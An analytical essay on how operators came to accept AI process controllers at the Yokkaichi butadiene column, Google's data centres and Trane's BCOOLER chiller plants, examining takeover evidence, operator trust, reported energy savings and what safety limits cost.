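None of the accounts mentions takeover drills. Operators could use the companies' existing simulator of the column to practise taking over from the states the controller tends to leave the plant in. METI's casebook says the project built a monitoring system to show the state of the process, which could help an operator judge what a takeover would involve. The casebook does not describe what the display showed.

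### What 840 hours without a takeover can show

In Control Global's article, Yoshiro Sakura cited the Yokkaichi trial's 840 hours without a manual takeover. This is good evidence that the controller could run the column for 35 days in winter, but it gives almost no information about how well a takeover would have gone, because the trial did not include one.

The trial is also weak evidence that takeovers are rare. If a controller needed one every 30 days on average, at random times, the chance of getting through 35 days without any would be

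$$e^{-35/30}\approx 0.31.$$

Nearly a third of such trials would have the same perfect record. A trial can also end without a takeover even though people considered one, as happened when the operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

The following four years are better evidence that takeovers are seldom necessary. Sakura said the controller had operated through regular shutdowns and maintenance without "model-related problems". But that does not rule out takeovers for other reasons, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection. Operators or another control system must also have controlled the valves while the column shut down and restarted, and the published accounts do not describe those handovers.

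The companies used past operating data to check how the controller would have handled earlier problems. This was a useful test of whether the controller could cope with a disturbance, but not of whether a person could take over halfway through one.

None of the companies has published a count of fallbacks or a record of how a plant recovered from one. BCOOLER certainly had fallbacks, since some of its searches returned nothing and its data had faults. Luo and colleagues mention a pause in one of the tests in August 2021 but give no reason. Gamble and Gao do not say whether Google's automatic failover had ever operated outside a test.

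A useful record of each fallback could be short, giving the trigger, the main readings and equipment settings at the handover, the same readings over the next two hours, and the time and reason for the restart. Plants with a distributed control system or a building management system usually store most of these data already.

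## Preparing operators to accept the controller

An operator who can stop a learned controller at any time has to decide when to do so based on what they already know about it. At Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres, people carried out the controller's suggestions for months before it could act alone. The BCOOLER team relied more on engineers' tests of the controller's predictions.

Preparation of this kind can make operators willing to let a controller run (acceptance) and can also lead them to expect good results from it (trust). Operators can accept and trust a controller without being able to predict its actions. For example, an operator may willingly leave a valve to a controller that has never spoiled a batch, yet not know whether the valve will open or close in the next ten minutes.

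### From the simulator to the control room

The Yokkaichi project began with training on a simulator, followed by a review by engineers. Operators then entered the controller's suggestions by hand for six of the project's 18 months before direct control began.

The simulator could show whether the controller could hold the liquid level while using waste heat, but not how the real column differed from the model. Yokogawa said in 2022 that the model came from the plant's design information, which would not include, say, a valve that had started to stick. Control Global also mentions actual plant data, which would have helped. The simulation did not include operators, so it did not show how they would react.

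Engineers then compared the controller's actions with plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its behaviour was difficult to explain, or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training and refinement. Control Global does not report how often that happened. This comparison is the only published step that could have ruled out a controller just for being hard to follow, but engineers apparently only had to be able to explain its behaviour afterwards. For example, an engineer may see on a chart that the controller opened a valve before the level began to fall, and work out why, without having been able to predict it.

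Past operating data are a limited test of a controller because they show only the results of what people did. According to a 2021 record from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, the test data covered the past year of the real equipment's operation. If an operator left a valve at 40% when the controller would have moved it to 50%, engineers can judge whether 50% looks sensible, but the data show only the liquid level that followed from 40%.

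Live data have the same weakness until someone carries out the controller's suggestions. Yokogawa's checklist for live data included whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. Product quality reflects the controller's performance only if people are following its suggestions, so this check probably overlapped with the hand-entry period. Yokogawa's customer story describes the two as a single step, during which the team also refined the model, so operators may have reviewed several versions of the controller. The companies did not publish the veterans' answers or say how many they asked.

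### Six months of entering suggestions by hand

During hand entry, the controller proposed valve settings and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If it made suggestions as often as the operators used to make adjustments, about every 15 minutes, it would have made about 17,500 in six months. Even if operators rejected only 5%, the team would have had almost 900 cases in which experienced operators disagreed with the controller. Neither company has published the number of suggestions or the share that operators rejected.

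In this stage, the real column also responded to the controller's choices for the first time, but only to those that operators accepted. If operators rejected the oddest suggestions, they never found out what those would have done. Because they entered the choices by hand, they may not have seen how fast the controller could act either. One person can't work both valves at once, so operators may not have seen the two valves move together until direct control began.

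An operator who reviews a proposed setting of 46% only has to decide whether it is acceptable, which is easier than predicting it. The team could have tested prediction during the six months by asking operators to write down the setting they expected before they saw each suggestion, then counting how often the two were within, say, 2 percentage points of each other. None of the companies' accounts mentions such a test. Yoshiro Sakura's statement that the long review helped operators understand and trust the model is plausible, but it is a manager's judgement of what operators understood.

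Control Engineering's *Promoting Excellence in Process Automation* describes a different way to gain operators' trust, used in a conventional automation project at FRI, an organisation that runs distillation columns for research. In the first control-room tests, none of the project's semi-automated procedures was completely satisfactory. Some ran too fast or too slowly, and others needed more checks or more flexibility. The team then ran the software offline, in parallel with the real operation, and adjusted the procedures until they closely mimicked the operators' own actions. According to Control Engineering, this increased the operators' understanding and trust.

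Operators can anticipate a procedure that mimics their own by asking themselves what they would do. At Yokkaichi, the companies wanted the controller to save more energy than manual operation did, so mimicking the operators closely would have defeated much of its purpose.

Yokogawa's later project at the Fadhili gas plant may have had no period in which operators entered the agents' suggestions by hand. Yokogawa (2025) describes simulator training, an evaluation of the agents' reliability and then integration with the DCS, but no such period. The company introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. This approach limits how much unfamiliar behaviour operators see at once, but if there was no hand entry, the agents were already in control when operators saw it.

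Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, described a similar progression across the industry in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). Customers first grew comfortable with AI that only gave advice, for example on maintenance, and are now moving to direct control. He said a typical deployment takes one to two years, largely because of testing. Experience with maintenance advice may make a company more willing to buy a controller, but it does not prepare operators for how the controller will move a valve.

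### Phone calls during the 35-day trial

Direct control began on 17 January 2022, and from then on operators only monitored the two valves. The operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI did so during this trial, after the six-month review. Months of judging the controller's suggestions had evidently not made its valve moves familiar to everyone.

This may be because operators rejected such moves during the review, or because the callers did little of the reviewing. The season could also have mattered. If the six months ended just before the trial, they ran from July to January, so operators had seen little of how the controller behaved in the coldest weather.

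The operators phoned even though they could have stopped the controller themselves. The terms of the demonstration may explain why. Chemical Processing reported that the project would count as a success only if the AI had full control of the column for at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown, which came after 35 days. If the 30 days had to be consecutive, a stop between the fifth day and the thirtieth would have made success impossible. For most of the trial, operators who knew this had a good reason to ask first, so their decision not to intervene is weak evidence that they trusted the controller. The customer story does not include the answer to their call.

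In the same interview, a member of the plant's staff said, "We had no worries at all." Both this statement and the account of the phone calls can be true because they concern different people. The nervous callers were operators, who had phoned one of the four interviewees: the manager of the production team, his deputy and two colleagues. The speaker cited the plant's safety equipment and the option of stopping the AI. An operator could trust those safeguards completely and still find the valve moves baffling.

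The phone calls are better evidence about predictability because the callers were reacting to what the valves were doing at the time. The statement about having no worries is general, and the speaker made it after the project had succeeded, for a Yokogawa promotional page. It is still reasonable evidence that the people in charge of the column accepted the controller.

Operators seem to have accepted it later too. The interviewee who took the calls said they now feel comfortable letting FKDPP run the operation. A staff member held an AI workshop for younger colleagues, asked which other areas they would like FKDPP to control, and got many more answers than expected. Yokogawa also claimed in 2023 that ending manual inputs had lowered mental stress, but gave no measurements.

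This comfort could have come from learning how the controller behaves, or from a long period in which nothing went wrong. One interviewee said that people could gain new know-how by watching the controller, which suggests some learning. But the same person said, in the present tense, that FKDPP "sometimes performs valve operations that humans would never think of", so it may still have been surprising people. Nobody in the interview describes a pattern that operators had come to expect, such as which valve moves first when it starts to rain.

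### Google's operators and the work of carrying out advice

Hand entry was a step toward direct control at Yokkaichi, while Google's first system relied on it until operators objected. Gamble and Gao wrote that the operators had learned some new best practices from the recommendations, but that carrying them out took too much work and supervision. The operators wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual step. DataCenterNews Asia quotes the aim of the change to direct control as "energy savings with less operator overhead".

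The published performance record for direct control starts in September 2017, more than a year after Google announced the recommendation system. Operators therefore probably had at least as long to get used to its recommendations as the operators at Yokkaichi did.

Their complaint is easy to understand, at least if the earlier system worked at the pace of the later one, which chose new actions every five minutes. At that pace, a person who needed two minutes to read, judge and enter each set of actions would spend 9.6 hours on a day's 288 sets. Gamble and Gao do not say how often the earlier system made recommendations.

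Operators who ask for automation have clearly accepted the system to some degree, but they may also have stopped finding the review worthwhile. Someone who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may approve the next one without much thought, so ending the review may remove less scrutiny than it seems to. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators rejected recommendations, so it is hard to say how much checking they still did.

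When the controller only makes recommendations, a person must carry out each one, so even a careless review gives the operator advance notice of the next command. Under direct control, the operator learns of a command only when it takes effect, unless a screen shows it beforehand. On a plant where the controller acts every five minutes, showing each command a minute early would restore some of that notice and would probably increase energy use only slightly.

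Direct control also changes how operators object. When the AI only made recommendations, an operator could skip one and wait for the next. After the switch to direct control, Google's operators could still override any AI action, but they had to notice it first. At Yokkaichi, the published option was to stop the AI altogether, and an operator might tolerate several doubtful moves before taking that much bigger step. Engineers also lose information, because each rejected recommendation was a record of disagreement, while a doubtful move that an operator tolerates may leave no record.

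Reviewing suggestions also keeps people thinking about the plant. At a press conference reported in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (Koul, 2022), Yokogawa's Dr Kanokogi said that people are still very important when something unexpected disturbs a process. He said they need knowledge and experience to bring it back under control, and that new staff take time to learn this. Operators who judge suggested valve settings all day get some of that experience, even if they no longer choose the settings.

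Automation also benefits operators, who no longer have to interrupt other work to enter settings and can't mistype them. Yokogawa listed preventing human error among the advantages at Yokkaichi. The companies reported the safety benefit of fewer typing errors but not the loss of advance notice, which is a separate effect.

### Testing BCOOLER against engineers' expectations

Luo and colleagues describe no period in which operators carried out BCOOLER's suggestions by hand. Staff could have watched the commands BCOOLER sent before AI control began, but Luo and colleagues do not say whether they did. The team focused on checking that BCOOLER's neural networks had learned what engineers already knew about the plant.

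Ordinary accuracy measures were not enough to test the networks, because the early ones had scored well while ignoring the commands. Luo and colleagues therefore used engineers' knowledge to write down how the predictions should change when a command changed, and checked these relationships against historical data. For example, running too many chillers at a low load should waste energy. They turned the relationships, a few dozen in all, into unit tests, which in software engineering are small checks that each cover one piece of behaviour.

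In one test, the team started with data from a moment when the chillers' setpoint was 42°F. They raised or lowered the setpoint by 0.5°F, left every other input alone, and compared the network's predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. Chillers generally use less power to make warmer water, so engineers might expect the half-degree rise to save 3 kilowatts. A network that predicts a saving of 2.5 kilowatts would be off by 0.5 kilowatts. A network that ignores the setpoint would predict no change and be off by 3 kilowatts, however well it predicts the plant's total energy use.

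The tests soon became too numerous to inspect one by one, so the team combined them into a single score, in which lower is better:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{d=1}^{N_r}\frac{|p_{d,r}-e_{d,r}|}{n_r}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the number of relationships, $N_r$ is the number of data points for relationship $r$, $p$ is the predicted change and $e$ is the expected change. Dividing by $n_r$ puts kilowatts, degrees and flow rates on a common scale. For most relationships, $n_r$ was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy use, the team picked a constant by hand because most of the variation came from the weather.

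Giving the networks fewer, better-chosen inputs improved the test results but sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse. The team accepted this because this score largely decided whether a new model went live, and because they wanted a model that correctly predicted the effects of its commands.

However, a low average error can hide a serious fault. Suppose there are 30 relationships, and one model has an error of 0.15 on each. Another has an error of 0.1 on 29 of them and 1.5 on the last, which might be the effect of an extra pump. The second model would rank higher because its average error is just under 0.147, even though its estimate of the pump's effect is far off. A sensible rule would also set a maximum error for each relationship.

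The tests also changed one command at a time, whereas BCOOLER could change many of its 12 commands at once. A model might correctly predict the separate effects of a colder condenser-water setpoint and a lower flow, but not their combined effect. And because each test needed an expected answer, engineers could not use the tests to evaluate a strategy they had never considered.

The tests made it less likely that a strange command came from a basic error in the controller's model of the plant. They did little to help operators predict the next command, because two models with similar scores could rank the candidate actions differently. Luo and colleagues do not mention showing the results to operators.

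The team also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller, which revealed limits that were too tight and helped the team study BCOOLER's strategies. Operators could have used these comparisons more directly. They already knew the rule-based controller, so a convenient way to describe an unfamiliar controller to them is to say how it differs from that one. An operator can remember and check a description such as "about 4°F colder than the rules would set on a mild day."

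To compare the two controllers' condenser-water setpoints fairly, Luo and colleagues selected moments with similar weather, building load, supply-water temperature and numbers of running chillers. Operators saw the two controllers on alternate days, so without these matched comparisons they could easily have mistaken a change in the weather for a difference between the controllers. Luo and colleagues don't report that the engineers shared the comparisons with the operators. At Yokkaichi, the two valves had no rule-based controller, so the operators' own judgement had to serve as the standard of comparison.

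The BCOOLER team also made the controller's goal easier for facility managers to understand by having it minimize power use over a fixed 15-minute period, within the limits, instead of discounting future use. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, energy use an hour from now would count about 89% as much as current use, and energy use a day from now would still count about 6%. Because the weight never reaches zero, few people could say what such a controller was trying to achieve on a given afternoon.

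The team also had technical reasons for using a fixed period, so the choice was not a sacrifice made for facility managers. Its networks had to predict the highest or lowest reading in a period, which is awkward with the usual methods for discounted rewards. Those methods would also have required a large search through possible actions during training.

A clear goal helps people judge a command afterwards, since a facility manager can check the power meter 15 minutes later. It is less useful to an operator trying to predict the next setpoint, because many combinations of temperatures, flows and pumps might use nearly the same amount of power.

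## Reported savings and the cost of the limits

Plant owners accept a controller that is harder to predict than written rules mainly because it saves energy. Measures that make the controller more predictable may reduce that saving. If a controller saved 14% without a limit on condenser-water temperature and 12% with it, the limit would reduce the saving by 2 percentage points.

None of the companies has published a pair of figures like that. They have published total savings, each measured against a different baseline, and a few observations about limits that increased energy use or helped the controller reduce it.

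### BCOOLER against a tuned rule-based controller

Luo and colleagues reported that BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. They expect larger savings at an average plant, because engineers had already tuned the rules at these sites while preparing them for AI control. If, for example, the tuning had cut energy use by 8%, a controller that used 9% less than the tuned rules would use about 16% less than the original ones (0.92 × 0.91 ≈ 0.84).

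A change in the weather or in the number of people in a building could easily hide a 9% difference, so the team alternated the two controllers daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, over two weeks each controller ran once on every day of the week.

The team also adjusted the results for weather and load. It sorted the hours into groups with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences according to the time spent in each. If $h_b$ is the number of hours in group $b$ and $s_b$ is BCOOLER's saving in that group, the overall saving is

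$$S=\frac{\sum_b h_b\,s_b}{\sum_b h_b}.$$

Averaging percentage savings over time can overstate the total energy saved. Suppose the rules use 200 kilowatts at low load and 600 at high load, and BCOOLER uses 20% less at low load and 5% less at high load. If each condition lasts 100 hours, the average saving is 12.5%, but BCOOLER saves only 7,000 of 80,000 kilowatt-hours, or 8.75%. In the reported results, BCOOLER did save a larger percentage in cool weather and at low loads. Luo and colleagues don't say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts, so the cut in total energy use may have been smaller than the headline figures.

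They suggest that one possible reason for the difference is that equipment runs close to its capacity in hot weather and at high loads, leaving less to optimise. BCOOLER still beat the rules under those conditions, but both tests took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, so a full summer would probably have produced a smaller percentage saving.

Alternating controllers daily also has a weakness, because buildings store heat. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests in buildings and suggested that stored heat can distort a comparison for several days. The team discarded two hours of data at each handover, but if BCOOLER let the walls and furniture warm up slightly, the rule-based controller would still have to remove that heat long after those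 two hours. The extra heat would raise the measured load, however, so comparing hours with similar loads should have cancelled most of the effect.

Savings grew during the test that Luo and colleagues plotted. Each point on their graph shows the average saving since the start, so the final figure includes the early weeks, when savings were lowest. For example, savings of 5%, 14% and 20% in three equally weighted months would average 13%. Luo and colleagues suggest that savings may have grown because of more training data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for savings. The totals also include any extra energy BCOOLER used while exploring and obeying limits that the team later relaxed. A mature controller might therefore have saved more in the same weather.

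### How often each controller met the constraints

A saving is worth less if it came from worse cooling. Luo and colleagues plotted how well both controllers met each outcome constraint, averaged over one of the tests. BCOOLER met the constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Luo and colleagues give no percentages in the text and no such plot for the other site, but they conclude that occupants were as comfortable under BCOOLER as under the rule-based controller.

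The rule-based controller's violations make BCOOLER's easier to interpret. Luo and colleagues had set some of the constraints too tightly, and both controllers violated them. If the team had published only BCOOLER's record, readers would have blamed the learned controller for violations caused by badly set constraints.

A violation rate doesn't show how serious the violations were. An hour with water 0.1°F too warm could count the same as an hour with water 3°F too warm. The fallback also affected BCOOLER's record, because the rules took over after any violation beyond the tolerated amount. The results therefore describe BCOOLER with the fallback, and without it the violations might have been longer or larger. An operator would care mostly about the combined system, because that is what ran the plant.

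### Google's data centres against their own past

Gamble and Gao measured the performance of Google's controller in kilowatts per ton, the power a plant needs for each ton of cooling. They reported that this figure was 12% below the historical baseline when direct control began and around 30% below it nine months later.

This measure adjusts for how much cooling the servers need, but not for the weather. The same plant uses less power per ton of cooling on a cold night than on a hot afternoon. The baseline came from the period before AI control, so the weather in the two periods could not match exactly, and Gamble and Gao describe no adjustment for this. New equipment or better maintenance could also have contributed to the reported savings.

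Their graph labels the line as trailing twelve-month performance, which would even out the seasons. But if each point averaged the previous twelve months, the first one, from September 2017, would mostly cover the time before direct control. Some of the rise from 12% to 30% would then come from older months dropping out of the average, and the controller would have improved less than the graph suggests. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, and the number of training examples did grow from about 12 million to more than 80 million over the same period. But since savings and training data both grew over time, the graph alone can't show that more data caused the improvement.

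Google reported in 2016 that its earlier recommendation system had used machine learning to cut cooling energy by up to 40%, according to *AI cooling optimization* (2026) by the research group Uptime Institute. The 10-point gap between that figure and the 30% for direct control doesn't measure how much the tighter limits reduced savings, because "up to 40%" is an upper figure for one system and 30% is an average for another at a later date. Uptime Institute warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always directly comparable and may be of little use to operators estimating what they could save at their own sites.

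### Steam at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials reported in 2023 that the controller had cut steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the announcement, the companies compared the new figure with the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be less than the column's total steam use.

The difference could be large. If a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour and 4 of those tonnes go to maintaining the level, a 40% cut in the 4 tonnes saves 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the column's total. The companies have not published the actual quantities. Control Global repeated the figure of about 40% in 2026 without the footnote's qualification, so its readers could easily mistake it for a cut in all the steam.

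The footnote also links the emissions figure to the same steam, so the 40% cuts in steam and in the carbon dioxide released in making it are one result reported in two ways.

The controller saved steam by using more waste heat from other processes. The column may have needed nearly as much heat as before while drawing less of it from the boiler. This saves fuel and money, but it differs from reducing the electricity a chiller plant needs. A plant with no spare waste heat could not save steam this way.

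The 40% figure comes from the announcement of nearly a year's testing. Yokogawa's (2022) earlier announcement of the 35-day trial reported energy savings without giving a figure. The companies do not explain how they measured the manual baseline, which months it covered, how much butadiene the column was making, or how they allowed for the weather. The later test covered both summer and winter, which makes a seasonal fluke less likely, but nobody outside the companies can check the calculation without those details.

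### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that sets how much air the supply fans push into a data centre. At a pilot site, it cut the fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) repeats these figures and says that the method is no longer an experiment.

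Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10 to 15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and around 5% in power with its FKDPP agents at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It gave no baseline and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

| Controller | Reported result | Quantity measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER | 9% and 13% lower | Energy used by the chiller plant | Tuned rules on alternate days |
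| Google's data centres | 12%, later about 30% lower | Power per ton of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| Yokkaichi column | 40% lower | Steam used to maintain the liquid level | Manual control |
| Meta's pilot | 20% lower | Energy used by the supply fans | Apparently the original airflow setpoint |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% lower | Amine and steam | Not published |

The differences between the reported percentages mostly reflect what each company chose to measure and how much room for improvement the old method left. Yokkaichi's percentage is the highest and BCOOLER's are the lowest, but BCOOLER's come from the strongest test.

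Khabbazi and colleagues' findings suggest that test methods affect reported savings. For a savings estimate to count as reliable, they required a test to compare the new controller with a measured baseline instead of a simulated one, cover all or most of a building, and run for at least seven days. By their count, 71% of the papers used methods that might give unreliable results. In commercial buildings, average reported energy savings, weighted toward longer tests, were 27% in tests of only part of a building and 13% in tests of whole buildings.

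The commercial tests that met all three conditions saved an average of 15% of energy. BCOOLER's savings were slightly lower, as one would expect against tuned rules. Its tests used a measured baseline for three months. An entry in the review's table matches BCOOLER's sites, duration and savings. Khabbazi and colleagues had one co-author at Trane, but their criticism covers the whole field and doesn't favour Trane's project.

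The review did not cover chemical plants, but one of its concerns applies to them as well. Cutting energy use in one part of a system can raise it in another part that nobody is measuring. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated heating a two-zone building for five cold days. An advanced controller ran one zone and cut its heating cost from \$10.17 to \$8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But the cooler zone drew heat from its neighbour, whose cost rose from \$30.49 to \$31.70. The whole building saved only \$0.62, or about 1.5%.

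BCOOLER controlled entire chiller plants, so it avoided that error, but it could still have shifted some work to the air system. Warmer chilled water saves energy at the chiller, though fans may have to move more air to deliver the same cooling. The constraints on water temperature limited this shift. The chiller plant's energy figure would not include the fans' energy use, which Luo and colleagues do not report. Meta's figure covers only the supply fans and the water, an even smaller part of the system.

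### No tests with one measure removed

Even a perfect measurement of the total savings would not show how much a particular limit reduced them. Researchers usually measure such effects with an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system and test it again. Luo and colleagues report no ablations for BCOOLER because the live tests were too short to run each version in many kinds of weather.

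A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the team wanted to compare the full controller with five versions that each lacked one measure. In a 90-day test, each of the six versions would get 15 days, with none left for the rule-based controller. If the saving varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the uncertainty in the difference between two versions would be about

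$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{15}}\approx 3.7$$

percentage points. A limit that cost 2 points would be lost in the noise. To reduce the uncertainty to 1 point, each version would have to run for 200 days, and by then the chillers might have become less efficient or a technician might have recalibrated a sensor.

The Yokkaichi accounts contain no comparison between tighter and looser limits either. As far as the companies have reported, the controller had rule-based limits throughout direct control. Its 40% saving shows that useful savings were possible within those limits, but not how much the limits reduced them. Without the limits, the companies might have saved 41% or 55%. The same uncertainty applies to Google's 30%.

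Meta kept its controller within fixed ranges of 65 to 85°F and 13 to 80% relative humidity, and published no results for wider or narrower ranges. Zhan and colleagues varied how closely their server-room controller followed past operation, but did not publish the saving at each setting.

The BCOOLER team could have estimated the price of a limit without changing the plant. At each decision, the software could have repeated its search with one limit removed, without sending the result, and recorded

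$$\hat c=\hat E_{\text{with}}-\hat E_{\text{without}},$$

where $\hat E_{\text{with}}$ is the predicted power use of the best action under all the limits and $\hat E_{\text{without}}$ is the prediction for the best action with that limit removed. If the two predictions were 305 and 299 kilowatts, the limit would seem to cost 6 kilowatts at that moment. If the search chose the same action both times, it would cost nothing. Repeating this for a few weeks would show which limits mattered and in what weather.

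The estimate would probably be too high. BCOOLER had never tried the forbidden actions on the plant, so its networks' predictions for them would be among the least reliable. Searching for the lowest prediction also tends to select actions that look better than they are because of prediction errors. The estimate would still help a facility manager decide which limits to question first.

### Evidence that some limits cost energy

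For a controller that predicts perfectly, tighter limits can never save energy. If the permitted actions $A'$ are a subset of a larger set $A$, then

$$\min_{a\in A'}E(a)\;\ge\;\min_{a\in A}E(a),$$

where $E(a)$ is the energy use that follows from action $a$. The best action in the smaller set is also available in the larger one. The limit costs nothing if the overall best action is still permitted, and otherwise it costs the difference.

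Gamble and Gao acknowledged that Google's narrower operating regime limited savings, calling this a "risk/reward trade off". The statement is credible because Google had little reason to understate what its system could do. But Gamble and Gao were judging savings that Google had not yet tried to achieve with the controller, and they gave no figure.

BCOOLER provides more direct evidence. Some of its limits were too strict and blocked actions that it would otherwise have chosen, even though the rule-based controller had already taken those actions safely. According to BCOOLER's predictions, these limits increased energy use, though the predictions could have been wrong.

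In those cases, the limits had blocked actions that operators had seen the rule-based controller take. When the team relaxed the limits, BCOOLER could save more energy and also behave more like that controller, so the cases do not show a conflict between energy savings and predictability. A limit can reduce the number of possible commands and still push the controller toward less familiar ones.

A limit probably also reduces savings more in mild weather than in hot weather. On a hot day at high load, most of the equipment has to run hard whatever the limits are. In mild weather the controller has more options, and BCOOLER's largest percentage savings came under those conditions. An owner could loosen a limit just for mild weather, but operators would then have to remember that the limit changes with the weather.

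### Colder condenser water

Savings and familiarity conflicted in BCOOLER's control of the condenser water, where its setpoints were lower, on average, than those under the rules. For example, if colder water makes the towers use 10 kilowatts more and the chillers 25 kilowatts less, the plant saves 15 kilowatts.

In Luo and colleagues' matched comparison of the two controllers, lower setpoints coincided with lower total power. A few matched points cannot prove that the setpoint caused the difference, but the physics supports that explanation.

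The operator loses a lot of predictability in exchange for the savings. The setpoint was the same every day under the rules, but BCOOLER varied it with conditions that the operator would have had to weigh mentally to predict it.

A limit could recover some of the familiarity, perhaps cheaply. Suppose the rules hold the water at 74°F, the best temperature in current conditions is 66°F, and the extra power in kilowatts at temperature $T$ is

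$$0.25\,(T-66)^2.$$

The rules then waste 16 kilowatts. If a limit kept BCOOLER from going more than 4°F below the usual setpoint, it would choose 70°F and waste only 4 kilowatts, keeping three quarters of the saving with half the change in setpoint. Many energy curves are fairly flat near their lowest point, so the last few degrees often save the least. But nobody has published such a curve for either BCOOLER site, and a real one could be steeper on one side or change with the load.

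Operators could also turn what the controller finds into a new rule. For example, they might notice that the best condenser-water temperature is usually about 7°F above a certain outdoor reading, and program that. The rule would save less than the controller, but anyone could predict what it would do. Something similar had already happened at Google, where operators learned from the earlier recommendations to spread the cooling load across more equipment. In such cases the fair comparison is between the learned controller and the improved rule, and an owner who chooses the rule gives up less than the reported saving.

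### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

BCOOLER's other surprising strategy was to set the chiller to 47°F, which offset a 2°F difference between two sensors' readings and brought the supply water to its 45°F limit.

A rule that no chiller setpoint may exceed the supply limit would have been a reasonable request and easy to remember, but it would have held the water at 43°F, 2 degrees colder than necessary. If each degree of extra cooling took 6 kilowatts, the rule would waste 12 kilowatts for as long as the sensors disagreed.

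Whether BCOOLER achieved its saving without undercooling the building depends on which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read too high, the building received water at 45°F, as intended. If the supply sensor read too low, the water was at 47°F and the building received less cooling than the facility manager had asked for. BCOOLER could not determine which sensor was wrong, because the constraint applied to the supply sensor's reading, which it treated as correct. Luo and colleagues add that even well-calibrated sensors may differ slightly, since they measure the water at different points.

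The disagreement can also end suddenly if a technician corrects the chiller's sensor. If the setpoint were at 47°F at the time, the chiller would start making 47°F water, and the supply would exceed its temperature limit until BCOOLER responded. An operator used to the 47°F setpoint would then have to stop treating that setpoint as normal.

Here the conflict between savings and predictability comes mostly from poor maintenance. With accurate sensors, a setpoint of 45°F would save the same energy and look right to operators. Until someone fixes the sensors, an on-screen note that the chiller reads 2°F high would explain the command without reducing the savings. The condenser-water strategy has no similar fix, because its savings come from the plant's physics.

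### Limits that helped the controller

The rule that tighter limits never save energy holds only for a controller with perfect predictions and unlimited time. BCOOLER had neither, and some restrictions probably improved its results.

The limits on commands made the search quicker by ruling out about 99% of the combinations. BCOOLER could instead have kept a random 1%, and would then have had a 63% chance of including at least one of the best 100, since

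$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

The best few hundred of the 10 million combinations may differ very little in energy use, so random pruning alone might have reduced the savings only slightly. The more important benefit was probably that no part of the one-minute search went to combinations the plant could not use.

The restrictions more clearly helped BCOOLER learn. It had few examples from its own control, and each additional choice meant more effects to learn from them. Using written rules to set the number of running chillers made learning easier and let operators anticipate that decision. The rules may have kept an unneeded chiller running at times, but a network trained on so few examples could have made worse mistakes.

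Limits can also protect a controller from its own prediction errors. Suppose 100 familiar actions would each use 300 kilowatts, and the networks' prediction errors for them have a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts. Another 100 unfamiliar actions would each use 310 kilowatts, and the errors for those have a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of 100 predictions is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value. The lowest prediction would therefore be about 295 kilowatts for the familiar actions and 285 for the unfamiliar ones. A controller that chose the action with the lowest prediction would pick an unfamiliar one and use 10 kilowatts more than necessary.

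BCOOLER's uncertainty penalty would narrow this gap. If the ensemble's disagreement matched the size of the errors, the two scores would become 297 and 295, and the controller would still make the wrong choice. A limit that excluded the unfamiliar actions would save the 10 kilowatts and avoid surprising the operator. As the controller gathered data about those actions, its errors would shrink, and the same limit might begin to block real savings.

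Meta's controller shows how much a controller with a narrow task can save. It chose only the airflow, while temperature and humidity stayed within their fixed range. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so under ideal conditions 7% less air saves 20% of the fan's energy. Meta reported that temperatures never left their permitted range during the pilot. An operator had only one learned setpoint to follow, and on average it may have been close to the old one.
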